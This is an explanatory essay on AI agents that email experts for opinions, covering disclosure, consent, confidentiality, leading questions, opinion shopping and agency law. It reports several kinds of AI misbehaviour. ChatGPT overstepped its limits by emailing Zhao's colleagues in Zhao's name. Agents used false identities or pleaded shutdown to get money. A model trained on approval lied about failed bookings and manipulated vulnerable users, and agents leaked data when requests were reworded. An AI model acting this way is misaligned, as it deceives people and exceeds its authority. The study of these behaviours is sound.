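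Ying Zhao, a professor at Ludong University, asked ChatGPT for research on ecological restoration on China's Loess Plateau and typed "please continue" several times. Without being told to, ChatGPT used the connected mailbox to ask Zhao's colleagues for raw data, attaching an outline of Zhao's research. The emails brought in data and opportunities for further collaboration. Zhao objects that giving an AI access to a mailbox does not mean agreeing to let it write in one's name. The colleagues have at least as good a complaint, because unless the emails mentioned ChatGPT, they had no way to tell that Zhao had not asked for the data they gave.

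Operators have a reason to delay disclosure, because it reduces replies. The best-known evidence comes from sales calls. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company to receive a call from a voice chatbot or a human worker. Customers who did not know they were talking to a chatbot bought as often as those who spoke to skilled salespeople. When the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80 percent. Customers became curt and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Purchases fell less when the chatbot disclosed this later in the call.

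Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found that disclosure had a similar drawback in an experiment with a cooperation game, in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Programs that passed for human got more cooperation from their partners than real people did. The advantage disappeared when partners knew they were playing against a program.

In other experiments, people responded more favorably to a computer than to a person. In *It's only a computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), an animated interviewer asked volunteers personal questions. Those who believed a computer controlled the interviewer were less afraid of revealing things about themselves than those who believed a person did. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. When applicants could choose between an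 AI interviewer and a human one, 78 percent chose the AI. The people in these studies had a reason to talk, such as a job, or a reason to prefer that no person was listening. A professor who receives a technical question from a stranger has neither, so the sales calls are probably the closer comparison, although nobody was asking those customers for expert advice.

If disclosure cut an agent's replies at the rate it cut the chatbot's sales in Luo and colleagues' study, a reply rate of 10 percent would fall to 2 percent. The missing 8 percent are people who would have refused if they had known, so they have not agreed to give their opinions to an AI. An operator could see the lost replies as a penalty for honesty, particularly since customers in the study rated the chatbot lower for being a machine when its performance had not changed. But people are free to decline to spend their time on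 a machine, even if their reasons are poor.

Besides saying that it is an AI, an agent also needs to disclose who runs it, what will happen to the messages it reads, and how many other people it has contacted. Kettemann complains that Velvet Vale disclosed what it was but not who was behind it or what would happen to the messages it had read. An expert might be glad to help a hospital's agent but unwilling to help the same agent if a drug company runs it. The number of other recipients can also affect whether an expert wants to help. Some people answer because nobody else seems likely to, and a letter about a professor's own formula suggests that the sender chose that professor carefully. That inference is wrong if two thousand others received a similar letter.

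### What happens to the answer

Kashyap Thimmaraju's case study of "Nyx Wave" makes an accusation about how an expert's answers were used. Nyx was a correspondent that questioned the cybersecurity psychologist Giuseppe Canale through one night in May. Thimmaraju's only part in the exchange was receiving copies of Canale's replies. He alleges that Nyx extracted knowledge in a fixed cycle, asking a narrow question, getting an answer and then asking another narrow question. Within hours, he says, an anonymous blog called "Pattern Bridge" published the results, including corrections to a diagnostic method, rules for the order in which to handle cases, and test specifications.

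"Extraction" is a loaded word for much of this. A good doctoral student also asks one narrow question after another, and Canale plainly agreed to the conversation by continuing to answer. The dates also weaken the charge somewhat, because at least some of the blog existed before Canale had said anything. By Thimmaraju's own account, the blog's pages date from 19 to 21 May, and Nyx's first email arrived late on 20 May.

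Publication is the more serious part. If Nyx posted the material without asking, it used Canale's answers in a way he had not agreed to by replying. People who write up what they learn from correspondence normally ask first or give credit, and a post on an anonymous blog gives no credit. The system Nyx asked about also belonged to Thimmaraju's company, so Thimmaraju had the most to lose even though Canale was the one answering. An expert can agree to the use of their own opinion but not to the release of someone else's technical details, and a quick series of friendly questions makes it easy to confuse the two.

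An expert might try to prevent this by asking for confidentiality. The agent might also offer it, as one agent did to Adrian Barnett before he refused to share his data.

Even a sincere agent would find such a promise hard to keep. A later session will keep it only if an earlier session saved the promise in memory with the answer and the model follows that note. The operator can usually read the mailbox and files where the reply is stored, and the text passes through the model provider's servers. Some agents also publish their own records. Aris, Alexander Yue's agent, described in its public log what it learned from an email Yue sent it, and it could have summarized Henry Shevlin's reply there too if it had managed to read it.

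An agent that has been told to keep information confidential may still reveal it. In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft and Huazhong University of Science and Technology published CI-Work, a test made up of 125 simulated workplace situations. In each one, a model has to use internal material to write to somebody without revealing the sensitive parts. For example, it might have to tell a client that a project is late without mentioning that the lead engineer is ill. Across the nine models tested, the share of cases in which a model revealed at least one sensitive item ranged from 15.8 to 50.9 percent, according to Huxiu.

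An agent that has received a confidential opinion is in a similar position, because it has to use the opinion in its work while withholding some of what the expert wrote. The risk of a leak also grows with each message. If an agent with the lowest leak rate drew on the expert's email in four separate messages, each with the same independent risk, the chance that nothing leaked would be 0.842⁴, or about 50 percent. For the model with the highest rate, it would be 6 percent. The real risk may well be lower, since the researchers built every situation around something sensitive and most correspondence contains nothing of the sort, but confidentiality matters only when there is something sensitive to protect.

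The CI-Work models leaked information during ordinary tasks. *Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, concerns people who deliberately try to get information out of an agent. According to Huxiu's summary, the paper found that an agent may refuse to reveal something sensitive, then reveal it when the same person rewords the request. Anyone else who writes to the agent could try this to find out what an expert told it.

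Technical design can protect experts more than promises do. The program that reads incoming mail could save an expert's opinion without their name, or delete the original email once the agent has used it. It could also record with each answer whether the expert allowed quotation, refused it or was never asked, and treat "never asked" as a refusal. An operator who wants to read or publish the reply could still do so, so a promise of confidentiality is meaningful only if it comes from the operator, identified by name. Without such a promise, an expert would be prudent to tell an agent only what they would post in public.

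### When an expert becomes a research subject

The Air-L members who asked for ethics approval were appealing to rules that cover less than many people assume. In the United States, the main federal rules on research with people, known as the Common Rule, apply only to research that involves human subjects. They define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to general knowledge, and a human subject as a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information, either by interacting with the person or by using identifiable private information.

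The words "about whom" exclude most requests for expert opinion. When a researcher telephones an engineer to ask how a bridge carries its load, the information is about the bridge. Whether an email from an agent falls on one side or the other depends on what the sender wants to learn:

| What the sender asks or records | What the information is about |
|---|---|
| Would your formula for counting ibex also work for software bugs? | the formula |
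| Which of these two trials is more reliable? | the trials |
| How do you feel about getting email from AI agents? | the expert |
| Ten test questions to which the sender already knows the answers | the expert's accuracy |
| Whether experts reply less often when the sender admits to being an AI | the expert's behaviour |

The recipient can recognise the third case but probably not the last two. Test questions look like any others, and an experiment on reply rates could use the question about ibex word for word, so an expert may be a research subject without any sign of it. An operator who follows the advice to weight experts by how well they answer test questions is also collecting information about the experts, and should tell them so even if no ethics committee requires it.

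Often no research-ethics rule applies when an AI agent contacts an expert. The Common Rule covers research that the US government conducts or supports, although many American universities apply similar standards to all their research. It exempts much survey and interview research with adults, for example when the answers are anonymous or could not harm the people who gave them. It does not cover a private individual like Quinn, or Jack Parnell, who runs ColonistOne from England at his own expense. Researchers also disagree about what they owe to people they study online. Margheim's *Experiments in Informed Consent on a Fandom Discord Server* finds expectations so ambiguous that scholars from different disciplines often misunderstand one another.

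In 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, tested whether papers written entirely by its research system could pass peer review. Reviewers might have judged the papers differently if they knew which ones a machine had written, so full disclosure would have ruined the test. The organisers of a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, agreed to the test, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. The organisers told reviewers that a few submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and let them opt out. One of Sakana's three papers scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned.

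Two other startups, Intology and Autoscience, also submitted AI-generated papers to ICLR workshops that year. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that neither had asked the conference first. The reviewers had volunteered to assess colleagues' work, but unknowingly spent that time supplying companies with evidence about their products. These papers may have been no worse than Sakana's, but Sakana's reviewers were able to decline, and giving them that choice hindered the experiment very little.

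The University of Zurich's experiment went much further. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers there used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it, to measure how often the comments changed people's minds. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model first guessed the recipient's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts so that the commenting model could tailor its argument to them. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI-generated comments, and the moderators heard about the study only after it was over.

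Those users had asked strangers to argue with them, so they had agreed to contact more explicitly than any professor with a public email address. But they had not consented to argue with a machine, to let it profile them, or to be subjects in a persuasion study. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but this advice was not binding. After the moderators made the study public in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

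The researchers argued that the study would not have worked if people had known about it. Sakana faced the same problem and solved it by telling people in general terms what might happen. An agent's operator who wants to study experts could similarly ask a group of them in advance whether they would accept some messages from an unidentified AI over the next six months. Fewer experts would take part, and those who did would be more tolerant of such messages. This would bias a study of tolerance but hardly affect a study of formulas.

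### Does a public address invite agents to write?

Defenders of unsolicited consultation can argue that scholars publish their email addresses so that people can write to them. A university page that lists an address does not restrict who may use it. Schoolchildren, patients, retired engineers and people who believe they have squared the circle all write to professors, and requiring an introduction would usually exclude those without connections. Many scholars also believe that people paid with public money owe the public some answers. Objecting to a short, honest and relevant letter because a machine wrote it seems arbitrary, especially when the machine may be asking for someone who could not have phrased the question as well.

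An agent does not wrong a statistician by sending one clear question about statistics, as long as it says it is an AI and stops when told to. This does not excuse an agent that hides what it is, publishes the reply or runs a covert study.

An invitation to make contact is also limited to certain purposes. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, Jay, the founder of DB Pro, objects that a comment on a public forum invites people to talk on that forum, not to email him. He adds that disclosing that the sender is an AI does not make an unwanted message welcome, just as a sales call does not become welcome by being identified as a recording. A professor's address is a broader invitation than a forum comment, but it is still meant for questions about the professor's work, not for a request for $20.

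Scale is a harder problem for the defence, because people gave their permission under conditions that have changed. A relevant, personal letter used to take perhaps half an hour to write, and that effort kept the numbers down without anyone setting a limit. Jay makes this point about personalised sales email, and it applies equally to scholarly questions. AI Weirdness describes an agent that sent six emails to one recipient within a minute. At that rate, ColonistOne could have sent all 2,150 of its letters in six hours.

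A big campaign harms nobody in particular. Nearly everyone on ColonistOne's list got a single letter, which was no more work to read because two thousand other people also received one. A recipient's burden therefore depends more on how many agents write than on how many letters each one sends. Jeff Sebo, for example, received 50 emails from iLands agents in one week. Reading them at two minutes each would take an hour and forty minutes, and giving each a twenty-minute answer would take almost 17 more hours. He could have agreed to any one of those emails but not to all of them, so his willingness to hear from strangers doesn't imply that he is willing to hear from every agent that finds his work relevant.

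Dishonest senders also use up the goodwill that sincere ones rely on. Burke, in *Academia*, describes AI-written scams that academics now receive, each built around something the recipient has published. Some offer a publicity campaign for the recipient's book. Others come from an invented reading group that wants to discuss the book and needs help with its costs, or from the editor of a fake journal that charges a fee. The scams open as a sincere question would, with evidence that the sender has read the work, so a scholar who has learned to delete them will delete sincere questions too.

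Jay proposes that an agent should contact only people whom its owner would have contacted personally. This would restore some of the old limit, since Parnell would hardly have written to two thousand researchers himself. Taken literally, it would also block the most useful letters, those to specialists whom the agent has found and its owner has never heard of. A better rule would require the owner to be willing to sign the letter after seeing the recipient's name and the question. Checking this would take the owner about a minute per recipient, which is little compared with the twenty minutes each expert is asked to give, but for two thousand letters it would take most of a working week.

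Recipients may filter requests themselves rather than wait for senders to show restraint. Shevlin told Fast Company Middle East that he expects everyone to get sustained, highly personalised email from bots, and that he might have to rely on his own agent to filter it. Such a filter could store the expert's terms, including which subjects he will discuss, how many questions he will take each month, whether the sender must name an operator, and whether anyone may quote his answers. An agent that wrote to Shevlin would then learn what he agrees to, which a published address doesn't show, before he spent any time on the request.

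## How the asking can shape the answer

An agent's email may help form the opinion an expert gives, even if the expert agreed to answer, knows that an AI wrote the email and replies honestly. The email's wording, attachments and tone can all change the answer, as can the number of reminders. An agent can also bias the overall result without influencing any expert, through its choice of whom to ask and what to report.

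Most of these effects can occur even when the agent has no stake in the answer. An agent can be said to aim at a particular answer if it would reword its question or ask different experts once its current wording or choice of experts stopped producing that answer.

### Leading questions

An agent could ask a pharmacologist "Does the evidence support the warning about these two drugs?" or "Isn't the warning about these two drugs out of date?" The second question suggests its own answer. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as leading if it suggests a desired answer, embeds an assumption or steers the person.

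Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer (1974) supplied the classic evidence that wording can change an answer in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*. They showed 45 students films of car crashes and asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other. For the others, the verb was "collided with", "bumped into", "hit" or "contacted". The average estimate was 40.5 miles per hour for "smashed" and 31.8 for "contacted". In a second experiment, 150 students watched a crash, and 100 of them then estimated the cars' speed, half from a question that used "smashed" and half from one that used "hit". A week later, all 150 were asked whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 in the "hit" group and 6 of the 50 who were not asked about speed.

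People also tend to agree with whatever statement a question contains. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) says one possible reason is that they don't want to contradict someone who seems to have authority. It adds that "don't you agree" questions are ambiguous because "yes" may mean either agreement or disagreement. An agent that saves only the "yes" could record the opposite of what the expert meant.

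Leading questions can be unintentional. By the time the model writes its email, the text it works from already contains a provisional conclusion, and the question will probably favor that conclusion.

A leading question makes the reply less informative. The expert in the worked example is normally right 90 percent of the time. Suppose a leading question makes them endorse 95 percent of true claims and 25 percent of false ones. The agent gets more endorsements, but each raises the claim's probability to 90 percent instead of 95, and the answer is worth 41.5 instead of 47. An agent that doesn't realise its question was leading will still put the probability at 95 percent.

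A question can also lean against the agent's own view. If the expert then endorses 75 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones, an endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true to 97 percent. But the expert also rejects more true claims, so the answer is worth only 39.5 and neutral wording is still best here. If acting on a false claim would be disastrous, though, leaning this way is the safer mistake. ColonistOne did roughly this when it asked researchers in its letters whether it had merely reinvented a known result.

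### A chatbot that agrees with the witness

An agent that exchanges several messages with an expert also reacts to each answer. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how such reactions affect memory. Two hundred people, split into four groups, watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three of the groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions about it, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had come on foot.

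One group filled in a form, another answered a scripted chatbot, and a third answered a chatbot powered by a language model. The researchers had instructed the third chatbot to agree with each answer and reinforce it. When someone confirmed that there was a camera, it said the answer was correct, speculated about what the camera had recorded and praised the person's attention to detail.

| Group | False memories right afterwards | False memories a week later |
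|---|---|---|
| No questions with false details | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and praised | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five suggested details. The form and the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly, so using a chat window made little difference by itself. People questioned by the agreeing chatbot did significantly worse than both other groups, which suggests that its feedback was responsible. Their false memories persisted for a week, but by then people who had read no false details also made more mistakes, and the gap between these two groups shrank from about 26 to 16 percentage points.

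The researchers told the chatbot to agree, so the experiment measures the damage from such behaviour but not how often agents behave this way. An agent can also agree just by being polite. If a pharmacologist writes "possibly the second trial" and the agent replies "Thank you, that confirms what I found", she may sound surer in her next message. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, lists affirmation among the interviewer behaviours that people may respond to differently, and describes research on AI interviewers as still in its early days.

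### Background material

Choosing background material neutrally is harder than wording a question neutrally. For example, an expert who is asked to compare two drugs but hasn't followed them lately will rely partly on the agent's summary of the evidence, which has to leave something out.

The amount of material also matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them. The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking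 to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether people thought the partner had made things up.

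The researchers had told these systems to persuade, which an agent asking for an opinion has no reason to do. But an email with thirty claims on one side of a question puts much the same pressure on its reader, whatever its purpose. An agent that searches for evidence that a warning is out of date will mostly find such evidence and pass it on. An operator with a financial interest could deliberately have the agent send an identical email.

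When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is reassuring about politics but helps little in a consultation, because the agent records the expert's opinion when the effect is strongest.

The agent's own tentative answer may be the most influential thing it can include. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelance workers 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The workers stated how likely each answer was, saw GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. (It was right on 75 percent of the questions.)

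After their research, the workers were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. They were right about 74 percent of the time, roughly what they would have scored by accepting every answer without research. Some said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and had taken this as confirmation.

If an agent emails an expert "I believe the second trial, is that right?", she may check the claim the same way the agent did. Her agreement is then weaker evidence than if she had reached the same view before seeing the agent's.

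### Flattery, pity and reminders

The science journalist John Horgan published an email from "Wren", an iLands agent, in *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life* (Horgan, 2026). Horgan had written in 2023 about a study claiming that science was becoming less disruptive. Wren told him about a new dispute over the study's data, set out both sides, admitted it had not read the full papers, and offered to write him a brief for $30.

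Horgan, who says AI freaks him out, was impressed. He particularly liked the mention of Captain Underpants, a series of children's books that had ended up in one side's data, and wrote that it was as though the agent knew him. But the detail came from the published dispute, so any lively summary might have included it. Despite Horgan's title, the email contains almost no praise, and the agent won him over by paying attention to his work.

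Wren wanted to sell something and didn't ask for Horgan's judgement, so the story only illustrates how such an email wins goodwill. In a real consultation, the question itself can flatter the expert. When an agent asks an ecologist whether his formulas for counting animals would also work for software bugs, answering "yes" implies that his work matters more than he thought. The agent doesn't have to intend this flattery, because it follows from choosing an expert whose work seems relevant.

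An agent can also appeal to pity without aiming to. If its instructions and memory show that it is running out of money, it may well mention this in an email. Wren told Horgan that the $30 would cover "the compute that keeps me running". Horgan also cites a Futurism headline about agents that ask for $20 and say they will be shut down without it, sometimes while pretending to be children. A low balance is a much weaker explanation for a false age, and the threat of shutdown is misleading on iLands, which doesn't delete dormant agents. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded test agents using false identities to pressure a real software maintainer.

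Pity probably affects whether an expert replies more than it affects her judgement. These effects become hard to separate when the agent earns money only if she says yes. She ought to know about this interest, but telling her is also a plea for help. The best compromise is to state the interest in one plain sentence, without saying what happens to the agent if she says no.

Finally, reminder emails can put pressure on experts. *Artificial Influence* (2023) predicted that AI systems could be more persuasive than people, partly because they never tire of a conversation and have no reputation to lose. The clearest recent evidence comes from Ivey and colleagues, who had five AI interviewers question 450 people about weight management, Asian American politics or AI at work. Repetition was the most common failure in the interviews that people rated worst. One person complained that they had been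 asked the same question six times and that their answer was still no.

That person held firm, but others may not. If an expert has a 10 percent chance of giving in each time an agent asks, the chance that they will have given in by the sixth request is 47 percent. The agent also can't rely on the expert to say they've had enough. People who felt uncomfortable in those interviews often reported it afterwards instead of telling the interviewer, so it kept probing.

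An AI agent may repeat a question because of a malfunction. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, had to discard their AI interviewer's first four interviews, partly because it repeated questions. An agent that contacts experts by email will write again if it loses its note about an earlier message. It should therefore record how often it asked, and give little weight to an answer like "fine, probably" that arrives after the fifth reminder.

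### Whether specialists are harder to influence

Almost no one in these experiments was an expert on the question. A pharmacologist knows which trials an email has left out, and her view rests on years of reading rather than one viewing of a short video. Recchia and colleagues say their result may not hold for expert judges.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. However, the better-informed people were still ordinary survey participants. The figures also measure only the gap between AI and human persuaders, not how much either changed the views of informed people.

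Wording can influence specialists' judgments. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) gave physicians statistics on surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the statistics showed the share of patients who survived, 84 percent of the physicians preferred surgery, but only 50 percent did when the same statistics were presented as the share who died.

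Specialists can probably spot one-sided background material in their own field, but they are less able to resist the influence of a question's wording. Their knowledge gives them no special protection against flattery, appeals to pity or repeated reminders. Agents also tend to ask about the edge of a specialist's field, as ColonistOne did when it asked an ecologist about software. The ecologist knows the statistics but may know little about how programmers miss bugs, so he is a lay person on that part of the question.

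### Opinion shopping

An agent can ask every expert a perfectly neutral question and still mislead its user. Suppose each expert has a 20 percent chance of endorsing a false claim, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n experts endorses it is

1 − 0.8ⁿ,

which is 67 percent for five experts and 99 percent for twenty. If the agent then reports only that "an expert endorses the claim", the sentence is true and nearly worthless.

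Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false at the start, and each expert endorses 80 percent of true claims.

| Experts who answered | Chance of at least one endorsement if the claim is false | Probability that the claim is true, given only that someone endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

The same twenty answers would practically settle whether the claim is true if the agent reported them all, because about sixteen experts would endorse a true claim and only about four would endorse a false one. At ColonistOne's reply rate, getting five answers would take about 180 letters, and getting twenty would take about 710. ColonistOne got about 60 replies, so at the same error rate it could have collected about a dozen endorsements of almost any false claim.

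Shopping for a favorable opinion works less well when experts make the same mistakes. If they always err together, the chance of a false endorsement stays at 20 percent however many experts the agent asks. So the variety that makes a group of experts more informative also makes it easier to find one who agrees with the agent.

A badly written instruction can cause opinion shopping that nobody intended. Suppose an operator writes, "Get an expert to confirm this before you publish." The operator only wants the claim checked, but the agent emails people until one confirms it, which takes five replies on average if the claim is false. A milder bias can arise even when the agent isn't seeking an endorsement. If it looks for experts by searching for "warning out of date", it will mostly find people who have written papers saying so. People who agree may also be more likely to reply, which would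 bias the answers further.

The agent can also distort an opinion when it summarises the reply. If the pharmacologist writes, "I'd lean towards the second trial, but only for patients with healthy kidneys," the agent may write in its memory notes, "Expert supports the second trial." This can happen unintentionally, because summaries leave out details. If the agent has a 90 percent chance of keeping the qualification each time it rewrites its notes, the chance that it survives four rewrites is about 66 percent.

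### What happens when approval is the reward

Training could turn these accidents into habits. In 2017, researchers trained a robot claw by showing people pairs of video clips and asking which came closer to a goal, such as grasping an object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how the claw learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the judges to be grasping it. This was easier than grasping the object and earned the same reward.

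A model that writes to its judge can also change the judge's mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a formal account of this. In the usual mathematical model of a learning agent, a fixed function R(s, a, s′) sets the reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. The paper replaces it with a family of functions

R_θ(s, a, s′),

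where θ stands for what the person currently wants or values, and the agent's actions can change θ. The agent can then raise its reward in two ways. It can do what the person already wants, or it can change the person so that they value what it does. The paper compares eight definitions of good behaviour in this setting and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

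For a contacted expert, θ would include her opinion of the agent's claim. Suppose a developer rewards an agent whenever an expert endorses its work, which happens 60 percent of the time. More careful checking would raise that to 65 percent, and a warmer, more leading email would raise it to 75 percent. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward, so it will favour the email. If the developer records only endorsements, the reward is the same whether an endorsement came from careful checking or a leading email.

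In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

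The researchers then made only some users easy to exploit. Even when these were just 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while it behaved properly with everyone else. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

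If 2 percent of ColonistOne's recipients were that easy to sway, it would have written to 43 such people, and the average reply would still have looked normal. Real experts are probably harder to exploit than these users, who were simulated by a small model and had descriptions that hinted at how gullible they were.

A later paper, *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), found the same kind of learning in a group vote. It used Avalon, a game in which players vote on proposed teams. The model in training could send one message before each vote, and was rewarded when the other players voted the way it was supposed to make them vote. Models from five families all got better at this. The voters were other AI agents, so the result shows that models can learn to shift a panel's verdict, but not that this would work on a panel of people.

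*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that, across six simulated environments, a model's tendency to manipulate depended on the task and was not a stable trait. In some tasks, telling a model to do well barely changed this tendency, but adding a new reward did change it. If this carries over to email, an operator who writes "try to get a clear endorsement" does less harm than one who rewards the agent for each endorsement. A platform where agents earn tokens from the people they write to is closer to the second case.

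No published account shows that any agent that wrote to experts in 2026 was trained on experts' approval. But the agents' underlying models learned partly from human ratings, which may be enough to make them flattering. An operator can also get a similar result without training, by trying ten versions of a letter and keeping the one that gets the most agreement.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask an open question and hold back the agent's own view until the expert has answered. "What do current trials show about combining these drugs?" doesn't suggest an answer. But it takes longer to answer than a yes-or-no question, and it may suggest that the sender has done no work. Whether a question is neutral is also partly a matter of opinion. When three people with experience in qualitative research rated interview excerpts for Ivey and colleagues, they agreed only moderately on features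 such as leading questions. The expert's own impression isn't a reliable guide either. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people who knew that an AI was interviewing them rated it as impartial, but an interviewer can seem impartial and still ask leading questions.

If the agent has to supply background, it should give the best case for each answer. A longer version of the confirmation-bias paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes an earlier experiment with 192 people. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong. The overall benefit was modest. They were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the other half and 75 percent for the model alone, and they had twice as much to read.

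An agent that fixes its questions in advance can't keep adjusting them until it gets the answer it was looking for. Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 students to a chat interview with an AI or a person. They wrote the twelve main questions beforehand and let the AI add only follow-ups, with instructions not to lead the students. The AI asked more than twice as many questions as the human interviewers and got about 65 percent more text per interview, with no detectable difference in how specific the answers were. Only students in the AI group skipped questions. The study measured the length, relevance and specificity of the answers, so it can't show whether the AI influenced the students, which it could still have done through its follow-ups. An agent that uses fixed questions also repeats any flaw in them in every letter, so it should drop a question when an expert points out that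 it makes no sense.

To counter opinion shopping, the agent should report how many people it asked, how many replied, and what each expert said. If experts have not agreed to publication, it can still give the totals without naming or quoting anyone. A dishonest operator could leave out unwelcome replies, so it would be better to give a third party the questions and the list of recipients before the first letter goes out.

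An agent's published record can mislead even if the agent consulted a single expert and reported the answer honestly. An operator who runs twenty such agents and publishes the record of only one has a 99 percent chance of finding an endorsement. The record therefore has to cover everything the operator asked on the subject. This still wouldn't reveal selection across twenty unconnected operators who each ask one expert and publish only if the answer is yes.

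A person can check the first agent's work, as can an agent that runs on a different developer's model and has not seen the first agent's conclusion. The checker is more useful summarising the expert's replies independently than questioning her too, because more questions would double the burden on her and two models may share a bias from learning from similar text. If the two summaries disagree, somebody can go back to the original email.

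Operators could also send half the experts one wording and half the opposite wording, then compare the answers. This works well with a paid panel but is impractical with strangers, because reliably detecting that a leading question raises agreement from 50 to 70 percent takes about 180 replies, or more than 6,000 letters at ColonistOne's reply rate. Simulated interviews can do some of this testing without bothering anyone. When Ivey and colleagues ran the same AI interviewers on simulated and real people, the number of leading questions in the simulated interviews closely tracked the number in the real ones. The simulation was worse at predicting how comfortable people would feel.

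Before relying on an opinion, the agent can send the expert the exact sentence it plans to record and ask for corrections. This gives her one more email to answer, and the agent can't take silence as agreement. She may also approve a sentence that is only nearly right, as the freelancers did when they accepted answers that nothing seemed to contradict. The agent can reduce that risk by using her own words, including the part about the kidneys.

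## Who answers for the question and for the advice

An expert who receives a misleading letter, or finds her reply misquoted online, will want to know who is responsible. An agent can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so responsibility has to fall on the operator, the developer and occasionally the expert.

It can be hard to say who is responsible for a question that an AI agent sends. Ying Zhao had only typed "please continue" during a literature search when ChatGPT emailed other researchers for raw data, according to Huxiu's summary of a Nature article published on 12 October 2026.

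### Access and authorisation

Zhao gave ChatGPT the ability to send email by connecting a mailbox, but people who grant an ability usually authorise only some uses of it. For example, a neighbour given a house key to feed the cat does not have permission to hold a party there.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) analyses such problems using agency law, the rules that apply when one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal). An agent can nearly always use the power it is given for more than the principal intended. Instructions are also nearly always incomplete, so the agent has to work out what the principal reasonably wants, and sometimes has to ask.

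A human research assistant who did what ChatGPT did would have failed this test. During a search for published research, "Please continue" means to keep searching. Asking for raw data is different, because it requests a favour from people Zhao may need to work with for years. ChatGPT also attached an outline of Zhao's research, and a scientist may have good reasons to keep unfinished work private. Kolt notes that a principal who must answer constant questions gains little from delegating, but a clarifying question here would have been almost no trouble, because Zhao was at the keyboard telling ChatGPT to go on.

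The researchers who received the emails saw a request from Zhao's own address and had no obvious reason to doubt it. Under the agency law doctrine of *apparent authority*, a principal whose own conduct makes an agent look authorised may be bound by what the agent does, even if the agent broke its instructions. The doctrine was made for human agents and mostly matters for contracts, but the same reasoning applies here. The researchers have some claim on Zhao, even though Zhao has a complaint about how ChatGPT behaved.

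Zhao's later conduct also matters, because a principal who learns of an unauthorised act and accepts its benefits may *ratify* it, or approve it after the fact. If Zhao used the data without telling the senders how the request came about, it would be difficult to keep disowning the request. The fair course is to tell each sender that ChatGPT wrote the email and ask whether they still want to share their data.

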